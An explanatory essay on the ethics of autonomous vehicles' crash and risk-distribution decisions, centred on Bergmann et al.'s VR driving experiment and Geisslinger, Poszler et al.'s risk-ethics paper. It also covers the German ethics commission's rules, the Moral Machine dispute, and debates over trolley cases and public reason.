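# Franziska Poszler and Colleagues on the Moral Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles and Their Social Acceptance

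## The question and the two papers that address it

The software that drives an autonomous vehicle will sometimes have to choose between movements that put different people at risk, and philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about the rule it should follow. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*. A vehicle is driving down a street with parked cars on one side and a sidewalk on the other. A child steps out from behind the parked cars, right in front of it. The vehicle can brake, but not in time to stop before it reaches the child, or it can swerve onto the sidewalk.

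If the sidewalk is empty, the vehicle should swerve. Bergmann and colleagues think every ethical view would agree, although even this easy version takes some judgment, because the vehicle has to break the rule against driving on sidewalks. Now suppose an adult is walking there and the swerving vehicle would hit them. One might hold that the child's life takes precedence, or that the adult, who is walking where pedestrians belong, has a stronger claim to protection than someone who carelessly steps into the road. This is a dilemma situation because every available action harms someone.

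Some people answer that the vehicle should just brake and stay on course. Bergmann and colleagues reply that a rule of always staying on course is itself an ethical position. Here it means that the car hits the child. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, discuss a physical argument for braking from a 2019 article by Rebecca Davnall. She argues that, because of how tyres grip the road, a car in such a dilemma always runs the least risk by braking in a straight line. They reply that this is not true when the people in danger are at different distances from the car. An adult some way down the sidewalk leaves the vehicle more room to slow down than a child directly in front of it.

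Bergmann and colleagues think better vehicles will make accidents rarer but not impossible for the foreseeable future, so they disagree with optimists who hold that autonomous vehicles will end accidents and the question will never come up. They still expected the vehicles to prevent a significant portion of road deaths, which numbered about 1.3 million a year when they wrote, or 2.2% of all deaths worldwide. They care what the public thinks of the vehicles' choices partly because this benefit will be lost if people reject the vehicles over how they behave in a dilemma.

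### Why software has to settle the choice beforehand

According to bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, human drivers act instinctively and make many of their decisions in accidents quickly and without conscious awareness. A court can later consider the circumstances and find that a driver who killed one person to save another acted unlawfully but was not to blame.

An autonomous vehicle, by contrast, has to identify what is around it and compare the alternatives, and it needs a principle for comparing them before it encounters the child. Its programmers have time to think, so they cannot use panic as an excuse. Their choice can also have wider effects than a human driver's decision in a single situation, because the same program may run in many vehicles and apply the same choice in all of them.

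The decision is a choice of trajectory, which is a path the vehicle could take over the next few seconds, together with its speeds along that path. Sensors first gather data about the surroundings. The software then classifies the detected objects, locates them and the vehicle, and predicts how other road users will move. The vehicle could physically take a continuous range of paths within the road's boundaries, and the planning software computes some of them as candidates. It gives each candidate a cost, a number that adds up whatever the developers want the vehicle to avoid, such as hard acceleration and jerk, the abrupt change in acceleration that throws passengers about. The vehicle follows the candidate with the lowest cost.

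Developers can use this number to account for ethics. For a danger to a pedestrian to count for more than an uncomfortable stop, or for as much as a danger to a passenger, the cost has to reflect it. If a developer leaves ethics out, the vehicle will still do one thing or the other when the child appears.

Geisslinger and colleagues also point out that trajectory planning has no default. A train stays on its track unless somebody throws a switch, but a vehicle's planning software computes staying in lane as one trajectory among others, and the vehicle selects it the same way it would select a swerve. It is therefore hard to say that a vehicle that stays in its lane and hits the child merely let this happen.

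The same procedure also governs uneventful driving. In *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, Poszler (2024) gives examples of the decisions that companies must program in advance, including whom to hit when a crash is inevitable and how much distance to keep from other people in traffic.

### The trolley problem and two moral theories

Philosophers had been arguing about a similar choice for decades. In the trolley problem, one must choose between letting several people die and causing the death of one. The German jurist Hans Welzel described such a case in 1951, and the British philosopher Philippa Foot made it famous in 1967. In Foot's version, the driver of a runaway trolley is heading for five men working on the track and can only steer onto another track, where one man is working. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, later gave the decision to a bystander, who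 can either do nothing and let five people die or pull a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one.

Geisslinger and colleagues say this story combines two questions, whether five lives outweigh one and whether killing a person is worse than letting a person die. They apply only the first question to vehicles, because a vehicle's planning software has no initial setting. They also have doubts about the thought experiment as a whole, since a real vehicle has many options, all with uncertain outcomes. The example of the street with the child fits the thought experiment only loosely, because it has one person on each side and the two differ in age and location.

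Most of the debate about trolley cases draws on two families of moral theory. Consequentialism judges an action only by its consequences. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, counts everybody's well-being equally and holds that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Deontology judges an action by whether it conforms to moral norms, such as duties and rights, and not merely by its results. A central example of such a norm is Immanuel Kant's demand that nobody treat a person merely as a means to an end.

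The two families mostly agree about the switch. A utilitarian pulls it because one death is a smaller loss than five. Many deontologists also permit it, and Thomson's explanation is that one may redirect an existing threat to spare lives but may not create a new one. They disagree about another of Thomson's cases, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a fat man off a footbridge into its path. The usual reading of utilitarianism allows the push if it saves more lives, while a deontologist objects that it uses the man as a tool. Most people also find the push harder to justify than the switch. A stricter position, the doctrine of doing and allowing in its rigid form, forbids even the switch because someone who acts where every outcome is bad becomes guilty, so one should do nothing and let the five die. Bergmann and colleagues regard this as the philosophical position closest to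 the view that a vehicle should always brake and stay on course.

Neither theory quickly settles the case of the child and the adult. A utilitarian may point out that the child has more years left to live. A deontologist has to decide whether swerving redirects an existing danger or creates a new one for someone who was not involved.

### The rules of the German ethics commission

Germany had tried to settle some of this officially before either paper appeared. The federal transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated and connected driving, which first met on 30 September 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The members included philosophers and lawyers, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of the German automobile club and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics in Munich who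 later co-authored the 2021 paper, was also a member. According to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, the commission was the first body in the world to examine these questions. It presented its final report in Berlin on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), and the government then adopted an action plan based on the results.

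The report, the BMVI Ethics Commission's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. Prevention comes first. Manufacturers should design vehicles so that dilemma situations do not arise, and vehicles should drive defensively, with as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, meaning people without a vehicle's protection, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Both papers then rely on rule 9, which deals with accidents that the vehicle can no longer avoid:

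- Any distinction between people by personal features is strictly prohibited. The commission names age, gender, and physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may set off one victim's life against the lives of others.
- "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice anyone who is not involved.

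The second and third items seem to conflict, because a program that reduces the number of injured people appears to make the kind of calculation that the commission forbids. Geisslinger and colleagues explain how the commission reconciles them. It regards sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims as impermissible, because that would violate their human dignity. It treats minimising the number of victims differently, as long as this rests on a forecast of probabilities and nobody yet knows who the victims will be. A programmer meets these conditions when writing the software, but it is less clear that a vehicle does once its sensors have detected a particular child and a particular adult.

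The BMVI Ethics Commission seems to have recognized this difficulty. Under its rule 8, a genuine choice between one human life and another depends on the actual situation, and developers cannot program it in a way that is ethically beyond question. Still, rule 9 largely decides the case on the street. The vehicle may not take the child's age into account. Whether it may sacrifice the adult depends on who counts as involved in creating the traffic risk, and Bergmann and colleagues think no one can reasonably say that people on a sidewalk create one. They read the rule as a clear ban on hitting such people, even to save more lives. On that reading, the vehicle has to brake and may not swerve into the adult.

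Under Rule 2, allowing the vehicles on the road is justifiable only if automated driving promises to reduce harm compared with human driving, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. The rule applies to the system as a whole, so it permits some accidents that a human driver would have avoided, as long as total harm falls. It matters most to the 2021 paper, in which Geisslinger and colleagues treat it as a reason to build risk assessment into the vehicle's planning.

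### The two papers and Poszler's part

*Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* appeared in the journal *Frontiers in Behavioral Neuroscience* on 28 February 2018. The authors are Lasse Bergmann, Larissa Schlicht, Carmen Meixner, Peter König, Gordon Pipa, Susanne Boshammer and Achim Stephan, all of Osnabrück University. Franziska Poszler is not one of them. Bergmann and colleagues ran a driving experiment in virtual reality, mainly to find out which factors people treat as relevant when a driving situation calls for moral judgment. They also wanted to start balancing people's intuitions against political norms and ethical theories, in the hope that society would eventually reach a well-informed agreement.

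Poszler's paper, *Autonomous Driving Ethics: from Trolley Problem to Ethics of Risk*, was published online in *Philosophy & Technology* on 12 April 2021. She wrote it with Maximilian Geisslinger, Johannes Betz, Christoph Lütge and Markus Lienkamp, all then at the Technical University of Munich. Geisslinger, Betz and Lienkamp worked at its Institute of Automotive Technology, and Poszler and Lütge at its Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. They aimed to express a vehicle's moral decisions as mathematics that an engineer could program, for every situation on public roads, including dilemmas. According to the paper's note on contributions, Geisslinger initiated the idea and made essential contributions to the conception and content, to which Poszler also contributed. Betz, Lütge and Lienkamp helped conceive the research project and revised the text, and Lienkamp gave the final approval.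 The paper's central formula should therefore not be treated as Poszler's own invention.

Poszler is a researcher in business ethics and AI ethics. She studied business administration and philosophy in Munich and organisational behaviour at the London School of Economics, and joined the Technical University of Munich's chair of business ethics in October 2019, according to TUM's profile *Franziska Poszler*. The university accepted her doctoral dissertation on 23 July 2024. Lütge supervised it, and the second examiner was Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who had written on the trolley problem and self-driving cars. The dissertation won first prize in the Roman Herzog Research Prize for the Social Market Economy in May 2025, according to the IEAI, the Munich AI ethics institute. She is now a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Vienna's Chair for Philosophy of Media and Technology, where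 she is working on AI ethics in healthcare, according to that university's profile *Franziska Poszler*.

The Munich paper does not cite the Osnabrück one, but the two share a concern. Geisslinger and colleagues set requirements that any ethical theory must meet before it can run in a real vehicle. It has to represent reality well enough, be technically feasible, apply to all kinds of situations, and yield decisions that can be explained to people. Their other requirement is social acceptance, because people will not adopt autonomous vehicles they do not trust.

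## Whether a decision rule must be accepted as well as justified

Social acceptance and moral justification can come apart. People may be content with a rule that has no good reasons behind it, and they may refuse to share the road with vehicles that follow a well-justified one. Bergmann and colleagues hold that a rule for dilemma situations needs both. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Autonomous vehicles will get into dilemma situations, so somebody has to choose a rule for them.
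2. The vehicles will save lives only if people accept them, and that may depend on how they behave in these situations.
3. People's intuitions do not by themselves show which behavior is right.
4. A theory or an official norm that ignores what people find morally important is not good enough either.
5. Society should therefore adjust intuitions, political norms and moral theories to each other until they fit, and program the vehicles accordingly.

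The claim about acceptance is a prediction with indirect support. Bergmann and colleagues cite earlier data in which people's choices in traffic dilemmas correlated strongly with how acceptable observers found those choices. This correlation does not show that anyone would refuse to buy or tolerate a vehicle because of its decision rule.

### Intuitions, the is-ought gap and reflective equilibrium

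The claim that intuitions cannot settle the matter comes from David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Even if nearly all drivers would spare a child and hit an adult, concluding that vehicles should do the same requires a further premise, such as that vehicles should do what most drivers would do. That premise is itself a moral claim, and no experiment can establish it.

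Bergmann and colleagues accept this. They follow the neuroscientist and philosopher Joshua Greene, who thinks scientific results can be useful in a moral argument if it also has a moral premise. So they leave it to moral theory whether the factors that people treat as relevant in the experiment should count.

To bring the two together, Bergmann and colleagues borrow a method from the philosopher John Rawls. One starts with judgments about particular cases and with general principles. Where they conflict, one revises whichever seems less secure, and repeats this until they agree. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium, and Bergmann and colleagues regard a rule that is part of it as morally justified. For example, the principle that age must never count conflicts with the judgment that a car should spare the child. Either the principle gets an exception for children, or people come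 to see their judgment as a prejudice. The result is not final, because living with the vehicles will change people's intuitions, and programmers would then have to revise the rule.

Bergmann and colleagues mostly respect the gap between "is" and "ought". They want society to discuss unpopular norms first, and to revisit the norms only if people's attitudes do not change. This gives a stubborn intuition real weight, but as a provisional moral judgment that people might still give up rather than as a psychological fact. However, Rawls meant considered judgments, and it is doubtful that a choice of lane made within four seconds is one.

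### The driving experiment

Bergmann and colleagues tested 216 people and excluded 15 who did not finish and 12 who did badly in the training trials, which left 189. The subjects were aged 18 to 67, with an average age of about 24, and two thirds were men. Most took the test at Osnabrück University, and the others at the city hall or a car inspection office.

Each subject wore a virtual-reality headset and sat alone in a car that drove at a fixed 36 km/h. Fog hid everything more than 55 metres ahead. When obstacles appeared in both lanes, the subject had four seconds to choose a lane and could not brake. The controls stopped working 15 metres before the collision so nobody could try to steer between the obstacles, and the screen went black just before impact. The experimenters did not tell subjects how to behave and truthfully assured them that nobody could watch their choices.

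| Choice | What subjects did | Position of the German ethics commission |
|---|---|---|
| One adult or a group of two, four or six | Spared the group in 95.4% of trials | Agrees, cautiously: programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable |
| A child or an adult | About 90% spared the child | Clashes: no distinction by age |
| An adult or an elderly person | 72% spared the adult | Clashes: no distinction by age |
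| A group in the road or one person on the sidewalk | Drove onto the sidewalk in about 90% of trials | Clashes: no sacrifice of uninvolved people |
| A group in the road or the driver's own life | Sacrificed themselves in 52% of trials to save two people, 57% to save three, 63% to save four and about 70% to save five or more | Clashes: nobody may expect people to sacrifice themselves |

Intuitions, the main moral theories and the commission agree only about the number of victims. Subjects spared the larger group whichever lane they started in, so they did not treat staying in lane as blameless. Bergmann and colleagues tentatively propose basing the vehicles' decision rule on minimising the number of victims, provided that the vehicle creates no new threat in doing so.

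The conflict over age is partly between two ideas of equality. We can treat people equally by ignoring their age, or by giving equal consideration to everybody's well-being, in which case a child's longer future counts for more. The subjects made choices that fit the second idea, and they also gave some weight to how badly someone would be hurt. The share who spared the child fell from 90% to 79% when the adult in the other lane was kneeling, with his head lower and more exposed. Bergmann and colleagues suspect that people would be less comfortable treating others differently by age if they were thinking about a just society rather than a single crash.

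The clash over the sidewalk is weaker than it looks. Only 2.6% of subjects never drove onto it, but they had no way of knowing why the group was standing in the road. Bergmann and colleagues call for experiments that make it explicit when the people in the road were careless. They also did not test the case that opens their paper, because their sidewalk trials involved adults but no children.

The results on self-sacrifice surprised the experimenters. On a mountain road, subjects had to drive into a group of two to seven people or into a chasm. 20% of subjects always saved themselves, 39% always sacrificed themselves, and 17% switched from saving themselves to saving the group once it was large enough. The other 24% followed no consistent pattern. These results are compatible with the commission's position, although Bergmann and colleagues see a conflict. Someone may be willing to drive into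 a chasm to save five strangers and still object to a manufacturer making that choice for her.

Overall, the subjects behaved more or less as utilitarians, but Bergmann and colleagues do not take this as a reason to adopt utilitarianism. They also warn against arguing for it on the grounds that it is easier to program. Utilitarianism is easier to program because it picks out one action in every case, whereas other theories often permit several, but this does not make it more likely to be true.

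### The social dilemma and the case for one rule

People are less generous when choosing a car to buy than they were in the simulator. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2016) ran six surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants approved of vehicles that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted other people to buy them, but for themselves they preferred vehicles that always protect their passengers. In the 2015 preprint, approval of sacrificing the passenger was 23% when this would save one pedestrian, and it rose to around 76% as the number of lives saved increased.

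Bergmann and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by looking after himself but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated. They see something similar when people buy an SUV for their own safety although it puts others at greater risk. Manufacturers would have a reason to advertise how well their cars protect passengers, and might sell more protective software to richer customers. Every buyer would then face more danger from everybody else's car. Bergmann and colleagues therefore want society to agree on one decision procedure for all vehicles, which amounts to a mandatory ethics setting.

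The reasoning supports having a uniform rule, but not any particular one. A law requiring every vehicle to put its passengers first would also be uniform. Bergmann and colleagues suggest a compromise in which vehicles favor their passengers unless saving others would clearly save more lives.

Participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' research disapproved of regulations requiring utilitarian vehicles and said they would be less willing to buy a vehicle under them. Such regulations could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. If acceptance matters for the reason Bergmann and colleagues give, this risk counts against requiring vehicles to sacrifice their passengers, and the commission's refusal to sacrifice passengers looks better than the driving data suggest.

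### How much weight the driving data can bear

Bergmann and colleagues concede that their sample may not be representative, but insist that this does not undermine their claims. That seems right for the claim that people treat age or numbers as relevant, but less convincing for claims about what society would accept. Their subjects, whose average age was 24, mostly chose to hit the elderly person, and a group of seventy-year-olds might choose differently.

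The subjects were in no danger. A subject who drove into the chasm saw a black screen for two seconds and then went on to the next trial. Bergmann and colleagues admit that this may distort the results on self-sacrifice, but add that without survival reflexes, subjects may respond morally rather than instinctively. They also worry that so many trials with simple head counts may have led subjects to think the experimenters wanted them to decide by numbers.

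Later experiments support the main pattern, with some exceptions. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, reviewed 29 papers and found that people in driving simulations usually spare the larger group and the younger person. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, report much the same results, but their paper should not count as further confirmation. They belonged to the same Osnabrück team and had the same number of subjects, so this is almost certainly the same experiment.

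The evidence on self-sacrifice is less consistent. Pucci and Gagliardi list a study of 15 people in which nobody chose it and a study of 60 in which most did, more often when they had less time. They also describe an experiment in which 32 drivers had two seconds and poor visibility, and only 43% spared five pedestrians at the cost of one, compared with 95.4% in Osnabrück. Even when the alternative was an empty path, only 62.5% avoided the five. Many drivers evidently failed to find the way out in time, so the 43% is weak evidence about their values. It does suggest that the four seconds in Osnabrück gave people time to choose that real drivers may not have.

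The Osnabrück subjects were steering themselves, and people may judge a machine differently from a human driver. Psychologists in Düsseldorf tested this in *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023). In their first experiment, 360 people judged crashes in which either a human driver or an autonomous vehicle had sacrificed the person inside or the pedestrians. Participants rated an action better the more lives it spared, whoever performed it, but they always found the same action less justifiable when the vehicle did it. Naming the vehicle "Alina" and describing it as if it had thoughts reduced the difference but did not remove it. So a rule that people approve of in a human driver may be the right one to program and still draw more criticism when a vehicle follows it.

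The most recent experiments are about ordinary traffic. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) showed people scenes without life-or-death choices and varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules, and whether a collision followed. Character, which the Osnabrück experiment could not pick up, had the strongest and most consistent effect on moral judgment. The participants in one of the two studies were 457 professional ethicists, who tended to agree about the scenes even though they favored different moral theories. Their agreement is encouraging for anyone who hopes for an equilibrium, but it may not extend from lane changes to deaths. Cecchini and colleagues also note that earlier simulations found that sidewalks and crosswalks can affect how willing people are to sacrifice someone, so the Osnabrück result on sidewalks may not be general.

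### The dispute over the Moral Machine

The objection that people had only two options has received most attention in connection with a much larger study, the Moral Machine. On this website, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, visitors decide whom a self-driving car with no safe option should kill. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, describe the results and the dispute about them. By 2018 the website had collected almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people. Being human rather than a pet raised a character's chance of survival by 58 percentage points, belonging to the larger group by 51, and being young by 49. Higher social status raised it by 35 points, though hardly anyone would want that preference in a vehicle's software. The preference for the young was much weaker in many East Asian countries.

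The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that the two-way choice had produced some of these preferences. They added a third option, to program the car to treat both sides equally. According to Paulo and colleagues, the share who wanted to save children over the elderly then fell from 96.1% to 22.2%. Part of the drop came from the wording, because the new option was the only one that did not mention killing. A second study of 843 Americans corrected this, and 38.8% wanted to save the young while 61.1% wanted equal treatment. The preference for saving more lives remained much stronger, at 81.6%.

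The Moral Machine researchers, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, answered in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). According to Paulo and colleagues, the researchers pointed to a part of the website where visitors could move sliders to correct the preferences that the software had inferred from their choices, and could put a slider in the middle if they wanted equality. More than half a million people had this opportunity and nearly all moved at least one slider, but the strong preferences, including the one for the young, remained strong. Paulo and colleagues are not fully convinced, since people who have just made 13 choices may not like to contradict themselves. They also find Bigman and Gray's option unclear, because "equally" could mean ignoring personal features or choosing at random, and few people would want a car that tosses a coin to decide between one victim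 and five.

This matters for the Osnabrück figures, which also come from forced choices. Their result on the number of lives probably still holds. But many of the 90% who spared the child might have preferred a vehicle that ignores age, as the commission demands.

The philosopher John Harris calls the Moral Machine useless and compares it to finding out whether the earth is flat by asking people what they would prefer. He argues that quick clicks on a website are not public morality, which grows out of history, culture and experience. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, replies that they never meant to settle what is right by a poll. He criticizes the German commission because citizens had no chance to voice their preferences, even where the experts disagreed. Paulo and colleagues side mostly with Bonnefon. They grant that majorities can be wrong, but argue that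 moral philosophers can be too, and that experiments have not shown philosophers' intuitions to be more reliable than other people's. Harris's point about quick answers still has some force against using such data directly in a reflective equilibrium.

### Reasons that all citizens can share

Even careful majority judgments may not be enough to justify a rule. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, start from what Rawls called reasonable pluralism, which means that citizens of a free society hold different religions and moral theories, many of them reasonable even though they contradict each other. Vehicles put people's lives and bodies at risk, so the state has to regulate them, but it cannot justify its rule to a Kantian by saying that utilitarianism is true.

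Brändle and Schmidt take a position between those of two other philosophers, Johannes Himmelreich and Geoff Keeling. Himmelreich holds that the choice of a rule is mainly a political problem, which calls for a compromise between people who disagree. Keeling objects that a society might agree on an immoral rule. Brändle and Schmidt think both have a point, and that it is a mistake to treat justification and acceptance as two separate steps. They propose starting with the moral commitments that all reasonable citizens already share, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus, and working out the most plausible system of these commitments, revising any of them if necessary. A rule is justified if it belongs to that system. They call the result a full reflective equilibrium, because it holds for all reasonable citizens and not just for one person.

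They give two main reasons for this demanding standard. First, a rule that citizens accept because it fits their own sense of justice is stable, whereas a mere compromise lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. Second, people govern themselves only if they can see the rules they live under as ones they would have chosen on reflection.

Brändle and Schmidt mention the Osnabrück experiment as a study meant to inform this kind of search, but by their standard its percentages cannot justify a rule. Even if 90% of people favored sparing children, that majority would still need reasons that an elderly citizen could also accept. She might accept the argument that everyone is a child at some point, or she might reject the rule as discrimination.

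The shared commitments may be few and vague. In that case, Brändle and Schmidt suggest holding the vehicles to roughly the same rules as human drivers as a stopgap. They have reservations about this, because traffic law is full of terms that are hard to turn into code and a machine could follow better rules than a human can. They even allow that a society might have to prohibit the vehicles. Much also depends on who counts as reasonable and what reasonable people actually agree about, and Brändle and Schmidt concede that it is easy to be wrong about what they agree on.

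Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, go further and argue that the question is political rather than moral. They define a moral question as one about what I should do, given that other people's interests matter in their own right, and a political question as one about what we should do, given our ends and means. A human driver in an emergency may face the moral question. A vehicle cannot deliberate, and the lawmakers who regulate its software have to ask the political question, so they should look for the rule that best serves their community's ends. For instance, a parliament could require vehicles to give priority to pedestrians because they are the weaker side, and because the same people walk one day and drive the next.

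On this view, lawmakers can learn from surveys what people value and should take this into account like any other social fact, but it does not make a rule right. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues would rather ask citizens, after discussion with experts, about the public good than about whom they would run over. Like Bergmann and colleagues, they favor shared software, and would treat all the vehicles in a territory as a single fleet.

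Brändle and Schmidt suspect that this approach cannot properly distinguish legitimate from illegitimate authority. This worry seems serious. If a community cared little about some minority, a rule that put its members at greater risk might still serve the community's ends. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues can answer that anyone can still criticize such a rule on moral grounds. But then lawmakers need to know when moral criticism should override the political answer, which is close to the question that the political approach set aside.

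## From the trolley problem to the distribution of risk

Whoever chooses the rule, whether a parliament or a moral theorist, first needs an accurate description of the choice a vehicle faces. Geisslinger and colleagues think the trolley problem describes it poorly, for three reasons. The deaths in the trolley problem are certain, but nobody knows in advance exactly how a real crash will turn out. It has only two options, while a vehicle can choose from a continuous range of trajectories. It also usually leaves out how the people came to be in danger, which may matter for who should bear the harm.

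### In defence of trolley cases

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had already made the complaint about certainty in 2016, when they argued that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling (2019) gives a good reply in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. On the standard account of choice under risk, one assigns a value to each possible outcome of an action, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. Trolley cases help to settle the values that this calculation requires.

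Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, doubts that values and risks can be separated so cleanly. She borrows an example about a city considering whether to build a stadium, where a construction worker might die. The city decides whether to build and how much to spend on safety, not whether to trade a worker's life for sports entertainment, and the risk is part of that moral question from the start. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, give a simpler example. A utilitarian clearly prefers one certain death to two, but it is less clear whether she prefers a one-half chance that one person dies to a one-third chance that two people die. The expected number of deaths is lower in the first case (0.5 against 0.67), but a utilitarian does not have to evaluate uncertain events by their expected value. So Keeling is right that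 a vehicle needs settled values, but those values alone do not determine how it should weigh risks.

Keeling answers the complaint about unrealistic options with an analogy from physics. The ideal gas law describes particles that take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law is a good guide to how real gases behave. In the same way, a simplified case with only two options can show whether some factor makes a moral difference. He imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. An autonomous vehicle can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving the crowd. If harm were all that mattered, the vehicle would have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, so something besides the amount of harm must matter.

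He concedes that trolley cases are a bad starting point for an algorithm that calculates what to do in a crash, since such algorithms rely on far more information than the vehicle will have. He thinks the cases help explain what makes an action right, and that engineers and philosophers can use this explanation when they design the vehicle. This brings him closer to Geisslinger and colleagues than one would expect from the title of his paper.

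The trolley problem's omission of how the danger arose is harder to excuse. If one person caused the danger by being reckless, it seems fair that he should bear more of the risk. Keeling replies that leaving out one relevant factor does not make the others irrelevant, and that nobody should expect imagined cases to provide the whole answer. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, adds that some of the trolley literature does address this. He cites Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, who find ways to distinguish involved from uninvolved people in the early papers by Foot and Thomson. The German commission relies on the same distinction.

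Nyholm also argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because working out why it fails shows what matters in real crashes. This is true, but it gives little reason to favor trolley cases in particular, since many other bad comparisons would be useful in the same way. He sensibly recommends using trolley cases as one method among several.

Geisslinger and colleagues have not solved the problem of responsibility either. They agree that a pedestrian who crosses on a red light should bear more risk, but their formula leaves this out because nobody has a method for measuring how much of the risk each person is responsible for. They instead suggest a discount for vulnerable road users as a group, since people on foot bring less danger into traffic than motor vehicles do.

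Bergmann and colleagues use trolley cases to find out what people consider relevant, not to tell a vehicle where to steer, so the three objections matter less here. They value these cases because an experimenter can easily adapt them to isolate one factor at a time, as they did in their driving experiment. But their results come from collisions that were certain to happen, which leaves open how much a factor should count when a collision is unlikely. They call for research on how people take likelihood into account.

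### Braking in a straight line

Davnall tries to remove the dilemma by appealing to physics. A tyre grips the road better when it rolls than when it slides, and it can transmit only so much force before it starts to slide. Braking and turning both use up this grip. A car that swerves must therefore either brake less hard, and hit whatever it hits at a higher speed, or skid. A skidding car is difficult for other people to avoid and may strike something side-on. According to figures Davnall cites, a driver's risk of dying at 30 mph is 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in a side impact.

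Justifying a swerve would also require information the vehicle is unlikely to have. Its sensors may not detect a third person standing behind two others, and it cannot predict whether frightened children will jump back onto the sidewalk. Davnall's argument is limited to cases with a single vehicle. For cases where a truck is coming straight at the car, she claims only that braking is a good enough policy to be worth considering.

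Geisslinger and colleagues reply that the people in danger may be at different distances. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. A child is 5 metres ahead and an adult is 10 metres away. If the car brakes in a straight line, it hits the child at about 38 km/h. If it swerves and loses a quarter of its braking power, it hits the adult at about 31 km/h. So Davnall is wrong that straight-line braking always gives the lowest impact speed. Her point about uncertainty still holds, because the calculation assumes that the car will not skid and that the adult will stay put. Braking still looks like a good default, but physics alone cannot justify it in every case.

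Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends a similar rule on moral grounds. He argues that a vehicle should not swerve to avoid someone if swerving would impose risks on others. He thinks this follows from how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed, and that even people who would divert the trolley should accept it.

### A car between a cyclist and a truck

Autonomous vehicles also have to decide where to drive when there is no emergency, and an emergency stop doesn't help with that decision. Geisslinger and colleagues take their main example from *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019), in which an autonomous vehicle is driving between a cyclist and a truck. If it moves closer to the cyclist, it shifts risk onto her, since she would be hurt much worse in a collision with a car. If it moves closer to the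 truck, it shifts risk onto its own passengers, since the truck is much heavier. Any position in the lane distributes risk between the cyclist and the passengers, even if nobody crashes. Over millions of such journeys, some people will be hurt because of the position the software chose.

Rahwan sees this as a reason to keep the trolley problem. In Prospect's *driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, he calls it an abstraction that captures trade-offs, and cites lane position and overtaking as choices that affect the risks to cyclists. The disagreement is partly about the name. But in the cyclist example, unlike in the original story, the vehicle can shift a little risk or a lot.

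Some companies have considered shifting risk away from their customers. A Google patent from 2014 describes how a vehicle might position itself in its lane to reduce its own exposure to risk. In 2016 a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said that the company's self-driving cars would put the people inside first. According to Nyholm, he took this back after an outcry. Geisslinger and colleagues find such plans alarming. As a precedent for regulation, they cite the European Union's ban on bull bars, the metal bars on the front of some cars, which were banned because they endangered pedestrians and cyclists. They admit that regulating software is much harder than banning a metal part.

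Krügel and Uhl tested what people want in such a situation. In December 2021 they surveyed 1,807 people in Germany, a sample representative by age, gender and federal state. Each participant saw a picture of an autonomous vehicle between two other road users and moved it left or right, in 99 small steps, to where they thought it should drive. The chance of a collision was very small but grew as the vehicle moved from the middle toward either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved.

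With one person in each of the other cars, participants put the autonomous vehicle almost exactly in the middle. When the numbers differed, they moved it closer to the car with fewer people, which made a collision more likely but a collision with many deaths less likely. They did much the same when told to imagine themselves inside the autonomous vehicle. The shift was modest, about eight steps from the middle on the fitted trend when one car held five people and the other held one. Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it, but this difference was only marginally significant.

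Misunderstanding probably does not explain the result, since 92% of the 108 participants in a follow-up knew that the middle was safest for them. However, the sample is less representative than it sounds. Krügel and Uhl (2022) reported in a preprint of the same title that more than half of the 4,104 people who started the survey failed at least one of two control questions and could not continue.

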